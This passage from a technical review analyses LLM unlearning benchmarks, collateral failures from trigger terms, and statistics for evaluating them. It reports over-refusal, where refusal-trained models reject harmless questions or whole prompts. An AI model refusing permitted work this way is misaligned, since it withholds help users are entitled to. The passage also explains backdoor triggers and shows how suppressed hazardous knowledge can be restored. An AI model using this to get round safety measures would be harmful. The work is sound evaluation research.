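Comprehension scores on retained authors fell after unlearning, even though the prompt contained the answers. This clearly indicates general damage, so the comprehension test is a useful control for the other formats.

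### ReLU in 2026

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) used ReLU to test their method, NSRU, in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*. NSRU trains the model to give a prepared safe reply to each forget question and lowers the probability of the original answer. It also restricts the weight changes to directions that the model's representations of retained text hardly use, which should protect other knowledge.

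One of their experiments helps explain what ORT found for refusal tuning. They retrained the model with the safe replies and the retain set, but without the part of the loss that suppresses the original answer. Its replies to forget questions then closely matched the safe ones, with a word overlap of 0.87. But when the evaluators supplied the beginning of the original answer and measured how much of the rest the model reproduced exactly, the score was 0.83, compared with 0.96 before unlearning. This test is much like filling in a blank at the end of a sentence. The model had learned to give a different reply to the question but could still finish the old one. With the suppression restored, the score on this test fell to zero.

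The table shows some of their ReLU results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after forgetting 5% of the authors. TRU is another method that trains on prepared refusals.

| Method | Cloze probability, forgotten authors | Odd one out, forgotten authors | Multiple choice, retained authors | Comprehension, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 33.0% | 26.5% | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 35.0% | 26.4% | 0 |
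| NPO | 0.005 | 25.0% | 39.4% | 0.156 |
| RMU | 0.001 | 28.0% | 23.9% | 0.135 |
| TRU | 0 | 25.0% | 33.9% | 0.181 |
| NSRU | 0.00001 | 21.0% | 55.8% | 0.493 |

The cloze result is good evidence for NSRU because it shows that the forgetting carried over from questions to fill-in-the-blank prompts. NSRU's cloze probability was about 0.088 for retained authors, roughly 6,000 times the figure for forgotten ones, and general damage can't produce a difference like that.

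The odd-one-out column is harder to use. Ju and colleagues treat a lower score as better, which makes 21.0% the best result, whereas the test's creators expect the score to rise after successful unlearning. The results don't give much support to either reading. If the questions had four options, a model guessing on all 200 would usually score within about three points of 25%, so 21.0% could easily come from guessing. The two highest scores come from the methods that broke the model, and a broken model that always outputs the same letter will be right on every question where that letter is the correct answer.

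More importantly, the published results omit multiple-choice questions about the forgotten authors. ORT suggests that a method built around refusals is most likely to fail on this format, so these would be the most useful TOFU results to have. The results also omit the model's scores before unlearning, so readers cannot tell how much of its reading ability NSRU preserved.

### A score of 24.67% in several languages

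Ju and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B on multiple-choice questions from WMDP. After unlearning with NSRU, the model scored 27.3% on the biosecurity questions and 56.5% on MMLU, compared with 63.6% and 57.7% for the base model. They then translated the WMDP questions into Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Biosecurity accuracy was between 24.43% and 24.67% in all three languages, and cybersecurity accuracy never exceeded the English score of 27.2%. They interpret this as evidence that the unlearning carries over to other languages.

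The biosecurity scores look too stable across languages to come from random guessing. They differ by at most three correct answers out of 1,273 questions, while a model guessing at random would vary by about 15 from one run to the next. This suggests that the model gave nearly the same letters in every language, perhaps the same letter for every question.

Something similar seems to have happened to the methods NSRU was compared with. The models unlearned with gradient ascent and with gradient difference both scored 24.04% on biosecurity, 26.89% on MMLU and 26.24% on related benign subjects. Two separately trained models are unlikely to agree to four digits on three tests unless both were choosing answers regardless of the question. RMU's MMLU score was 22.95%, even though the published RMU version of the same model still answered 63.2% of college biology questions correctly. NSRU's advantage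 over these baselines is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with a well-tuned competitor.

Counting how often the model chose each letter would show whether this happened in the translated tests. Ju and colleagues also don't give the base model's scores in the three languages.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared multiple-choice with open answers for twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP's biosecurity questions. For the open version, they included two solved examples of short answers in the prompt. They then used a second model, trained to classify whether one statement follows from another, to check whether each reply implied the correct answer.

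| Model | Open replies that imply the correct answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70% | 68–73% |
| NPO | 2% | 1–3% |
| Refusal tuning with answer preservation | 7% | 6–9% |
| RMU | 16% | 14–18% |
| DPO | 24% | 22–27% |
| ELM | 38% | 35–40% |

On multiple choice, NPO scored 28% and RMU 27%, so they would look equally successful on an ordinary WMDP test. But their open answers differ. In a published example, the NPO model repeated one meaningless string, while the RMU model wrote a phrase that made no sense as an answer.

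Fan and colleagues examined the scores the models gave the four answer letters before choosing one. NPO had pushed all four down to similarly low values, far below the nonsense tokens the model preferred to output. RMU had kept a pattern closer to the original but changed the order of the letters. NPO also did much worse than RMU on benign tasks that require written answers, such as following instructions and solving arithmetic problems, although the two scored similarly on multiple-choice tests of general ability. NPO's 2% is therefore a poor measure of removal, because a model that can't write coherent answers will fail to state a fact even if it still has the knowledge.

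RMU's 16% shows the opposite pattern. Doshi and Stickland measured 71.0% for the same base model on these questions in multiple-choice form, so at 27%, RMU kept about 4% of the base model's above-chance score. On open answers, it kept about 23% of the original score, most of which a multiple-choice test alone would have missed.

This is the reverse of ORT's result, where gradient ascent and refusal tuning left more knowledge intact on multiple choice than in the formats where they worked best. The difference may come from RMU's sensitivity to technical terms, which Thaker and colleagues had triggered with a single wrong option. Four answer options put many more of those terms into the prompt than the question alone does, so an open question gives the model fewer of them to react to. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but an easy test would be to add the options to the prompt and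 still ask for a written answer.

Refusal-based methods fit ORT better. As a group, they did worse than the other methods on multiple choice, while their results on open answers varied widely.

It isn't clear how much of RMU's 16% is leftover knowledge. Some questions are easy to answer with common sense, and the judging model makes mistakes. The figure was 17% with a larger judge and 12% with GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of judge matters somewhat but doesn't change the overall result. There is no baseline score from a model that never learned the material.

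### Questions that don't need the question

Another weakness of multiple choice is that the options alone can hint at the answer, which affects what counts as chance. Test writers tend to make the correct answer longer and more carefully worded than the wrong ones, so most people would choose D from these options without seeing a question: A. Iron. B. Copper. C. Tin. D. A mixture of copper and tin, which melts at a lower temperature than copper.

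WMDP's biosecurity questions have this problem. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of them, and that options such as "All of the above" were usually correct. The paper also tested a small model, gemma-2b-it, with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 172 questions correctly in every order. It still answered 39 of these correctly in every order when the question was removed from the prompt.

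O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. A model that knows nothing about the subject could therefore score well above the 25% expected from random guessing, and an evaluator might mistake this for evidence that knowledge survived unlearning.

The same fact casts doubt on very low scores. If a model can score 46% from length and phrasing alone, a competent model that lost only the hazardous knowledge should often score above 25%. A score of exactly 25% suggests that unlearning also stopped the model from using clues unrelated to biology. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, models never trained on most of this material scored slightly higher on multiple choice than models whose knowledge had been suppressed after training.

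They made two revised versions of the test. For the first, they showed three language models only the answer options and removed the 405 questions (31.8%) that all three answered correctly. If the models had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on about 20. The remaining 868 questions are harder to answer correctly without the relevant knowledge.

However, this filter shifts the floor because it removes the questions where shortcuts work and keeps those where they mislead. If the longest-option rule got all 405 removed questions right, it would score about 21% on the rest, below the 25% expected from guessing. An evaluator should measure the floor by giving the unlearned model and the base model the options alone, and then compare those scores with the scores on the full questions. Each model's gain from seeing the question is better evidence of knowledge than its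 distance from 25%.

The second version has 1,076 questions and presents each of the four answers separately. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each one as a reply to the question, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. Guessing still scores about 25%, but the model can't compare the options, for example by length. O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "All of the above" as an answer.

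Answers of different lengths need an adjustment, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole string. For an answer of $n$ tokens with probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_n$, a common score, which ReLU's cloze test also uses, is

$$\left(q_1 q_2\cdots q_n\right)^{1/n}$$

A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 for each token has a total probability of 0.25, while a six-token answer with 0.7 for each token has only 0.12. The shorter answer therefore scores higher unless the scores are adjusted for length, which makes them 0.5 and 0.7. The adjustment can overcorrect when a long answer ends in a stock phrase that any model would predict, so it reduces the influence of length without removing it.

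A fill-in test is still only one format. In ORT, gradient ascent had its largest measured effect on fill-in-the-blank questions, so similar methods may look better on the 1,076 questions than in other formats. RMU might look worse, since the prompt no longer contains three wrong options full of technical terms. Running both revised sets on the same model would show whether the format raises or lowers its score.

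## Harmless questions that contain the same keywords

If a model fails every question about how the body makes and uses insulin, however the question is worded, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may be reacting to "pancreas" and "blood sugar" as well as to "insulin". Benign questions that contain these words can separate the two explanations, because a model that has only lost the knowledge will still answer them. These questions form one row of the two-by-two design.

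The idea comes from tests of over-refusal in chat models. *XSTest* (2023) pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones to find models that refuse a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, someone who asks how to kill a Python process only wants to stop a program. Refusals are easy to spot, but an unlearned model may instead give a fluent wrong answer, so the harmless questions need known answers.

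### A virus name as a wrong option

When Thaker and colleagues replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", RMU's accuracy fell by 28 points across all subjects, to near chance, and by nearly 30 points in college biology. Accuracy fell less in college chemistry and in virology, where RMU was already at about chance. The paper reports the overall drop as "28%", but this means percentage points, because RMU started at about 57% and a relative drop of 28% would leave it at 41%, well above chance.

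They also tested RMU combined with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal representations during training to make the unlearning harder to undo. This version scored below chance (25%) in every category, so making the unlearning harder to undo seems to have made the collateral failure worse in this case. A score clearly below chance would mean that something drew the model to wrong options, perhaps the inserted term itself. Counting how often the model chose "SARS-CoV-2" would show whether the term had this effect.

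Dang and colleagues call the missing property retain-robustness, an unlearning method's ability to preserve general knowledge when benign questions contain words from the forget set and the user isn't trying to attack the model. They repeated the swap with nine methods on Zephyr-7B. Three work on internal representations: RMU, Adaptive RMU, which adapts the size of the random target to each text, and RSV, which adds a random vector to the original representation instead of replacing it. The other six combine NPO, DPO or SimNPO (a simplified NPO that doesn't need the base model) with a KL or MSE penalty for departing from the base model's predictions on retain text.

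The table shows MMLU accuracy. The last column is for models trained with random noise, a remedy explained below.

| Model | Usual questions | With the trigger term | With the trigger term, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| RSV | 56.6% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| NPO + KL | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
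| NPO + MSE | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| DPO + KL | 53.7% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| DPO + MSE | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |
| SimNPO + KL | 55.9% | 33.3% | 41.9% |
| SimNPO + MSE | 55.9% | 31.2% | 52.5% |

Dang and colleagues report average accuracy reductions of 23.3% for the representation methods and 43.3% for the preference methods, expressed as percentages of the base model's accuracy. Guessing would give a reduction of about 58%, so DPO with MSE, at 58.4%, did no better than guessing. Compared with each model's own score on the usual questions, the average losses are about 10 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

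The paper concludes that representation methods are consistently more robust. The averages for Zephyr support this, although NPO with MSE did about as well as Adaptive RMU. On Mistral-7B, NPO with KL did better than RMU (31.4% compared with 27.2%). The choice of penalty also mattered a lot, with MSE much better for NPO and much worse for DPO.

The reported 19.0% reduction for RMU is relative. It equals a loss of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 28 in Thaker and colleagues' test. Dang and colleagues don't explain the difference. They trained their own RMU model, and training runs may differ in how strongly they tie the reaction to particular words. The inserted term may also have differed. Their sample prompt contains "SARS-CoV-19", which isn't the name of any virus and may be a weaker trigger.

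The larger figure isn't an outlier. When Dang and colleagues applied RMU to other base models, the swap lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 34.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 58.2% to 27.2% on Mistral-7B. A result from one model and one term is therefore weak evidence of how a method will behave elsewhere.

### Why a single word could be enough

In a backdoor attack, someone adds poisoned examples to a model's training data, each pairing a trigger with a wrong output. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning does much the same by accident. The forget set acts as the poisoned data and the retain set as the clean data, since training pairs the forget set's text with a random representation or a refusal.

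Unlearning does not train the model to react only when a question needs the target knowledge. With RMU, retain text pulls the representations of common words back towards their original values, so words that occur mainly in the forget set are probably the clearest remaining signal for when to react.

Dang and colleagues support this account with a theorem about the effect of inserting a trigger term into a benign question. Let $z$ be the representation of the question at some layer, $z+\epsilon$ its representation with the term inserted, and $f$ the rest of the network.

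1. Assume that $\epsilon$ is small and random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance $\eta$ in every direction.
2. Because $\epsilon$ is small, the change in the output is approximately linear: $f(z+\epsilon)-f(z)\approx J^{\top}\epsilon$, where $J$ contains the rates at which the output changes with each component of $z$.
3. A linear function of a normal variable is also normal, so the change in the output follows $\mathcal{N}(0,\ \eta J^{\top}J)$.

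The output therefore shifts at random, and the typical size of the shift grows with $\sqrt{\eta}$. Suppose the correct option leads the next-best option by 1 unit, and the shift in this lead has a standard deviation of 0.6. The model will then switch to the next-best option about 5% of the time. If the trigger disturbs the representation twice as much, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the model switches about 20% of the time.

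This implies that a larger scale $c$ for RMU's random target should make the model less robust. Dang and colleagues varied $c$ and found that accuracy on the edited questions tended to fall as $c$ increased.

The prediction may be right even if the theorem's assumption is wrong, and there are good reasons to doubt that assumption. RMU pulls the representations of forget-set tokens towards one fixed direction, so the disturbances should mostly point the same way and not average out to zero. They may not be small either, since the method aims to move these representations so far that later layers can't use them. With DPO, the training target is a refusal, so the output should shift towards refusing rather than in a random direction.

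The evidence for the assumption is a set of plots that project the disturbances at layer 7 onto their first two principal components. The points look roughly normally distributed and are centred near zero. But the plots show only two dimensions of a representation that has thousands. Principal component analysis also usually begins by subtracting the mean, which centres any data on zero, and Dang and colleagues don't say whether they did this. Reporting the average disturbance in the full space, and how much of it points towards RMU's target, would be more informative.

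They also conclude that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. Collateral failure alone can't establish this, because a model could both lose a fact and become sensitive to a word. Another of their experiments is better evidence. They compared the internal representations of the unlearned and base models to find the direction in which unlearning had shifted them, then removed that direction from the unlearned model. For Zephyr with RMU, this raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 28.0% to 64.0%, almost the base model's 64.5%.

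### Training with random noise

The proposed remedy, random noise augmentation (RNA), changes only how the model trains on retain text. The retain loss usually keeps the model's representations or predictions close to the base model's. RNA adds a little Gaussian noise to the base model's representation at one layer and uses the result as the target. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances, including those from trigger terms.

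All nine methods have higher scores in the last column of the table. DPO with MSE improved from 24.9% to 56.0%, while NPO with MSE gained only three points. Accuracy on the WMDP questions rose by between 0.5 and 3.3 points, so unlearning was slightly less effective. Dang and colleagues tried 10 to 14 noise levels for each method and reported the best, which overstates the remedy's benefit if they chose the level using the same questions.

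Simpler ways of preventing overfitting worked less reliably than RNA, though weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, beat it for SimNPO with KL (45.4% against 41.9%). Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised NPO with MSE to 58.7% on the edited questions, the best score of any unlearned model. But that model was robust because it had unlearned almost nothing, as its WMDP accuracy was 51.9%, close to the base model's 54.4%.

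A second theorem estimates the probability that RNA cancels the harm from a trigger term. With $\nu$ for the variance of the added noise and $r$ for the factor by which the term increases the model's sensitivity, the published probability is

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1+r}\right)$$

The variances in the proof give $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ instead of $1+r$, but either way the probability never exceeds one half. The proof also treats the RNA model as the original unlearned model with noise added, which leaves out anything the model learns from training with the noise. The measured scores are much better evidence for RNA than the theorem.

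Models trained with RNA generally regained more of the target knowledge after further training than models trained without it, even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia text. So RNA can reduce failures on harmless questions without removing the knowledge more thoroughly, and passing the keyword test after RNA isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed.

### How closely to match the benign questions

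Benign questions can differ in how close they come to the target knowledge. These examples continue the insulin case and assume that the developer wants to remove only knowledge of insulin's physiology.

| Level | Example | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Term as a wrong option | Which planet is nearest the Sun? A. Venus B. Mercury C. Insulin D. Mars | A reaction to the word, or trouble with an odd option |
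| Term mentioned in passing | A nurse putting away the insulin asks which planet is nearest the Sun. What is the right answer? | A reaction to the word, or trouble with irrelevant detail |
| Same topic, permitted content | In which decade did doctors first treat a patient with insulin? | A reaction to the word, or loss of related knowledge |

Questions that use the keyword as a wrong option are the easiest to produce in bulk but the least natural, since few users would list insulin as a possible answer to a question about planets. Questions that mention the term in passing are closer to ordinary use. Questions on the same topic are the most realistic, but their results are the hardest to interpret because truly removing the target knowledge might also affect the model's answers to them.

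Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extend the wrong-option version in *BLUR*. They compile a list of keywords for each dataset, such as the 200 people in RWKU or the technical terms extracted from WMDP's forget text, and replace one or more wrong options with randomly chosen terms. One of their algebra questions offers "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme, alongside three numbers. Using many terms reduces the risk that the results reflect something unusually disruptive about "SARS-CoV-2". But replacing several options makes the question easier, because a model can rule out everything that isn't a number. Comparing the base model's scores on the original and edited questions would show how much easier.

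Comparing against the base model doesn't rule out the possibility that unlearning made the model fragile in general. Such a model might answer incorrectly when any strange option appears, whether or not the term came from the forget set. A separate test by Dang and colleagues provides some evidence of this. They altered the spelling of MMLU questions in ways chosen to mislead the model. The base model scored 33.6%, and the nine unlearned models scored between 19.2% and 30.8%.

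An evaluator could separate the two explanations with a placebo, an equally rare term from outside the forget set, inserted in the same place. For "insulin", the placebo could be "keratin", another protein. For "SARS-CoV-2", it should also have capitals and digits and take about as many tokens, like "SN 1987A", the name of a supernova. Suppose an unlearned model scores 57% on the usual questions, 54% with the placebo and 45% with the trigger term. Three of the 12 lost points would then come from inserting any odd term, and nine would be specific to the trigger. A single pair of terms could mislead, so the evaluator should use at least a few dozen pairs.

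Neither Thaker and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues used a placebo term, and the keywords in BLUR all come from the forget data. Dang and colleagues came closest when they ranked two-word phrases from WMDP's forget documents by how similar in meaning they were to the document as a whole. The more similar phrases did more damage as wrong options, which suggests that a phrase's content matters and not just its oddness. But even the least similar phrases came from the forget set, so they may have acted as weak triggers.

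Longer phrases from the same documents also tended to lower accuracy more. RMU's accuracy was 52.7% with a two-word wrong option and 41.8% with a 16-word one. Accuracy also fell for the other two representation methods and two of the preference methods. The other four preference methods, which were already close to chance with two words, improved slightly. This test has no base-model scores, and a 16-word wrong option might distract any model.

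Another of their experiments did include a proper control, using whole examples instead of single terms. They first gave solved examples from either the forget set or the retain set to a Llama-2 model trained on BBC news, then asked it about articles in the retain set. In one run, RMU was too weak to reduce the model's knowledge of the forget set, yet the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 55.0 after retain examples and 51.0 after forget examples. Unlearning therefore probably didn't cause the four-point gap. The base model's scores should confirm this, but its published score with retain examples (64.2) is identical to its score on forget questions and may be a copying error.

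### Two questions in one prompt

A user may also ask about something the model should have forgotten and something it should know in the same message. The prompt that combined questions about Nikolai Abilov and Adwoa Ampomah was one of many that Thaker and colleagues built from TOFU. They asked models meant to forget 10% of the authors retain questions alone, and then together with a forget question. For each joint reply, they measured the word overlap between the correct answer to the retain question and the part of the reply that answered it, or the whole reply if it had no clear parts.

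DPO and ECO did well on the retain questions alone but much worse on the pairs, mostly because they refused the entire prompt. Gradient ascent scored about the same on both, but its scores were already lower on the retain questions alone. They may have stayed stable because gradient ascent doesn't react to the author's name, or because it had already damaged the answers that such a reaction would have harmed.

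This experiment lacks a control in which both questions are about retained authors. TOFU models are trained on one question at a time, so a second question could confuse them whatever its subject. *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) includes this control, and its results change how the experiment should be interpreted. Models unlearned with methods that teach refusals often rejected the second of two retain questions, and did worse on it than on a forget question asked alone. When given two forget questions, they answered the first correctly more often than when it was asked alone.

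These models had learned something about the format as well as about the authors. They tended to answer the first question and refuse the second. When the retain question comes first, this looks like perfect unlearning, because the model answers that question and withholds the forgotten fact. When the forget question comes first, the model reveals the forgotten fact and withholds the permitted one. A benchmark that uses only one order can therefore badly overstate or understate how well a model has unlearned.

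Jeung and colleagues average over both orders. They score the answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap, similarity to the model's earlier answer and a language model's judgement. Their separability score is

$$\text{SEPS}=\max\left(\text{average retain score}-\text{average forget score},\ 0\right)$$

The table shows some results for Llama-2-7B after forgetting 1% of the TOFU authors. The two middle columns come from questions asked one at a time, and higher scores are better throughout. Every method also trains on the retain set. Maximum entropy pushes the model towards giving all next tokens the same probability on forget text, and answer preservation keeps the model from refusing retain questions as well.

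| Method | Retained knowledge | Forgetting | SEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| NPO | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| DPO | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Refusal tuning with answer preservation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

Maximum entropy had the best results on single questions but could barely separate forget questions from retain questions when one prompt contained both. Its SEPS score was close to zero, and so was gradient ascent's. Gradient ascent tended to answer both questions, which left the target knowledge accessible, while maximum entropy answered neither, so it failed on the harmless question too. The SEPS score doesn't distinguish these failures, so an evaluator should report the retain and forget averages separately.

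A SEPS of 1 isn't a realistic goal. Even when TOFU's reference model answers questions about authors it wasn't trained on, its answers share some wording with the correct ones, so ideal unlearning would leave the forget score well above zero. Jeung and colleagues don't report a reference model's SEPS, which would show how high a score is possible.

The proposed remedy is to train on prompts that contain both kinds of question, in both orders. With refusals as the target, this raised SEPS to 0.55, though the model did slightly worse than the best methods at both retaining knowledge and forgetting. The remedy also worked with up to eight questions in a prompt, although that test had only ten prompts for each arrangement. However, the training prompts and the main test use the same numbered-list format, so a high score may only show that the model has learned to handle such lists. Mentioning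 an author the model was trained to forget, in a question about something else, would better test whether it still reacts to names.

BLUR provides a larger set of joint prompts, with 400 for TOFU, 200 for Harry Potter, 1,702 for RWKU and another set for WMDP. One prompt contains a question about what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised, followed by one about the name of a bear's kingdom in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. Hu and colleagues find that unlearned models give much less of the retained information in response to joint prompts than in response to the retain question alone. They also find that simple methods such as gradient ascent often match or outperform newer ones, which is consistent with Thaker and colleagues' experiment.

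Both findings need the controls from SEPS. Hu and colleagues' TOFU prompts put the forget question first, which is the order in which refusal-trained models did worst. Comparing these prompts with a single retain question also doesn't separate the effect of the forgotten subject from the effect of having two questions. Adding prompts with two retain questions and reversing the order in half of the joint prompts would address both problems, using questions BLUR already has.

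### How much loss on related topics is acceptable?

If a model that has unlearned hazardous virology fails an algebra question because one option names a virus, the unlearning is clearly faulty. Failure on an ordinary virology question is harder to interpret. In WMDP, MMLU's virology questions are treated as knowledge to keep, but RMU, the benchmark's baseline method, reduced accuracy on them to about chance. In RWKU, a model should score low on questions about the 200 target people and high on neighbouring facts, but the baselines don't achieve both.

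Thaker and colleagues argue that such targets may be impossible to meet because neither benchmark defines exactly what to remove. If the permitted questions depend on the target data, successful unlearning should lower their scores too. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem for RWKU by writing new retain questions about subjects unrelated to any of the 200 people. This makes a failure easy to interpret, but the benchmark no longer tests neighbouring facts, where users are probably most likely to notice a loss.

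Dang and colleagues take the opposite view and expect unlearned models to keep college biology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to WMDP's. Their results suggest that much of the loss on college biology is avoidable. With no trigger terms inserted, Llama-3-8B with RMU scored 34.7% on college biology. After training with random noise, it scored 60.4%, or 37 more correct answers out of 144, while its accuracy on the WMDP questions rose only from 31.4% to 34.6%. If the model couldn't lose the hazardous knowledge without also losing college biology, the two scores should have risen together. Mistral-7B improved less on college biology, from 25.0% to 38.1%, but its WMDP accuracy didn't change.

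Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions, without removing anything from the model. With the classifier, the virology score was 49.4%, close to the base model's, which seems to support the same conclusion. But this shows only that the questions are easy to tell apart, and the knowledge behind them may be harder to separate.

On TOFU, the reference model determines how much loss is acceptable, because the unlearned model should still answer anything the reference model can. Without a reference model, the developer has to decide which neighbouring facts the unlearned model should keep, preferably before seeing any results. Some questions will be hard to classify, such as Hu and colleagues' example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines, a routine medical question about a substance that is also a potential weapon. An evaluator can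 report scores for such questions separately, without counting them as either forgetting or collateral failure.

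## Summary metrics, statistical tests and a worked example

The two-by-two design gives four accuracies each for the base model and the unlearned model, and three numbers can summarise these eight. $A_B$ denotes the base model's accuracy and $A_U$ the unlearned model's. The suspected cue appears in the original target questions but not in the edited ones.

The recovery gap is the number of points by which the edit helps the unlearned model more than it helps the base model:

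$$[A_U(\text{edited target})-A_U(\text{original target})]-[A_B(\text{edited target})-A_B(\text{original target})]$$

The collateral gap is the number of points by which a trigger term in a benign question hurts the unlearned model more than the base model:

$$[A_U(\text{benign})-A_U(\text{benign with term})]-[A_B(\text{benign})-A_B(\text{benign with term})]$$

The recovery share expresses the unlearned model's rise as a fraction of the largest rise one could expect, which would bring it level with the base model on the edited questions:

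$$\frac{A_U(\text{edited target})-A_U(\text{original target})}{A_B(\text{edited target})-A_U(\text{original target})}$$

Both gaps are difference-in-differences measures. Economists use the same subtraction to estimate a policy's effect, with a group the policy didn't reach in place of the base model.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator has 400 pairs of target questions and 400 pairs of benign questions, all with four options. The figures in this example are invented.

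| Questions | Base model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Target, original | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Target, edited | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Benign, without the term | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Benign, with the term | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The recovery gap is (0.48 − 0.30) − (0.62 − 0.65) = 0.21, and the collateral gap is (0.68 − 0.45) − (0.70 − 0.71) = 0.24. The recovery share is 0.18 / 0.32, or 56%. An ordinary evaluation would include only the 0.30 and the 0.68, which look like successful unlearning.

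McNemar's test checks whether the unlearned model's rise from 120 to 192 correct answers could be luck. It uses only the questions whose result changed, because the others carry no information about the direction of the change. Suppose 100 wrong answers became right and 28 right answers became wrong. The statistic is

$$\frac{(100-28)^2}{100+28}=40.5$$

If the edit had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is a very poor explanation for this result.

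McNemar's test doesn't use the base model's results, so the recovery gap needs its own interval. For each pair, the evaluator subtracts the base model's change from the unlearned model's change, then averages these differences and computes the standard error of that average. Suppose the base model lost 40 correct answers and gained 28. If the two models' changes are unrelated, the standard error is about 3.4 points and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 14 to 28 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired differences of this kind. Treating the two wordings as separate sets of questions would increase the standard error of the unlearned model's rise in accuracy by about a quarter.

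### When the subtraction misleads

The recovery gap assumes that, without any cue-dependence, the edit would change both models' scores by the same number of points. This assumption fails when the edit makes the questions much harder. Suppose translation into Hindi lowers the base model's score from 70% to 40%, while a model that has truly lost the knowledge scores 25% in both languages. The recovery gap is then 30 points even though the model recovered no knowledge, while the recovery share is correctly zero.

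In the invented example, the base model lost 3 of its 40 points above chance. The unlearned model was only 5 points above chance, so a proportional loss would be about 0.4 points, and the gap would shrink from 21 points to about 18. That difference is tolerable, but when the base model's score falls by 10 points or more, it is better not to report the gap.

Filtering the seed questions causes a similar problem. In the earlier example of a filter that lets lucky guesses through, the base model scored 100% on the original questions by construction and 89% on harmless edits of them. A model that had forgotten everything would show a recovery gap of 11 points. The remedy is to ask the base model the original questions again with the options shuffled, and to use the new score in place of the 100%.

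The recovery share can take almost any value when the base model's score on the edited questions is close to the unlearned model's score on the original questions, because the denominator is then near zero. Refusals also inflate the share, since an edit that only turns refusals into guesses raises the numerator. Unanswered questions therefore need chance credit before the share is computed.

### A harmless edit as a control

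Even a sound recovery gap doesn't prove that the missing cue caused the recovery, because unlearning might have made the model sensitive to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how easily such sensitivity can mislead. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead.

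They then repeated an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama models. This time, each edit had a control, a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the tokens. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Matching the amount of change is important because paraphrases that altered more tokens changed more answers. On one task, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, and those that altered 60% changed 14%. The study used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects.

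In unlearning tests, the control for target questions is a paraphrase that keeps the suspected cue but changes the wording as much as the paraphrase that removes it. The evaluator subtracts this control's effect, just as they subtract the effect of a placebo term for benign questions.

### Resampling by seed question

The interval of 14 to 28 points assumes the 400 pairs are independent, which is reasonable only if each pair comes from a different seed question. Suppose the evaluator wrote five edits for each of 80 seeds, and results for edits of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5. The 400 pairs then carry about as much information as 400 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 133 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.7 times as large. The increase can be larger on real benchmarks. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the shared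 passages and 0.44 without doing so.

Resampling whole seed questions handles this without any formula:

1. Draw seed questions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each seed drawn, include all its edits and both models' answers to them.
3. Recalculate the gaps and the recovery share.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

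Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this procedure to measure how fine-tuning on harmful advice changes a model's behaviour, with 30 seed questions, each worded six ways. Kaplan also had every model answer every question twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so comparing them tests the statistical method. On one set of questions, the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the number expected by chance. An unlearning evaluator can do the same check with one extra run.

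A report of "no recovery" should also state how much recovery the test could have missed. By Kaplan's rule, a test will detect a change of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time. With a standard error of 3.4 points, that change is 9.5 points, so the suite in the invented example could easily miss a recovery of 5 points. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many seeds. After a null result, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. If the recovery gap had been 2 points, the 90% interval would run from −3.6 to 7.6, and the evaluator could rule out only recoveries above 7.6 points.

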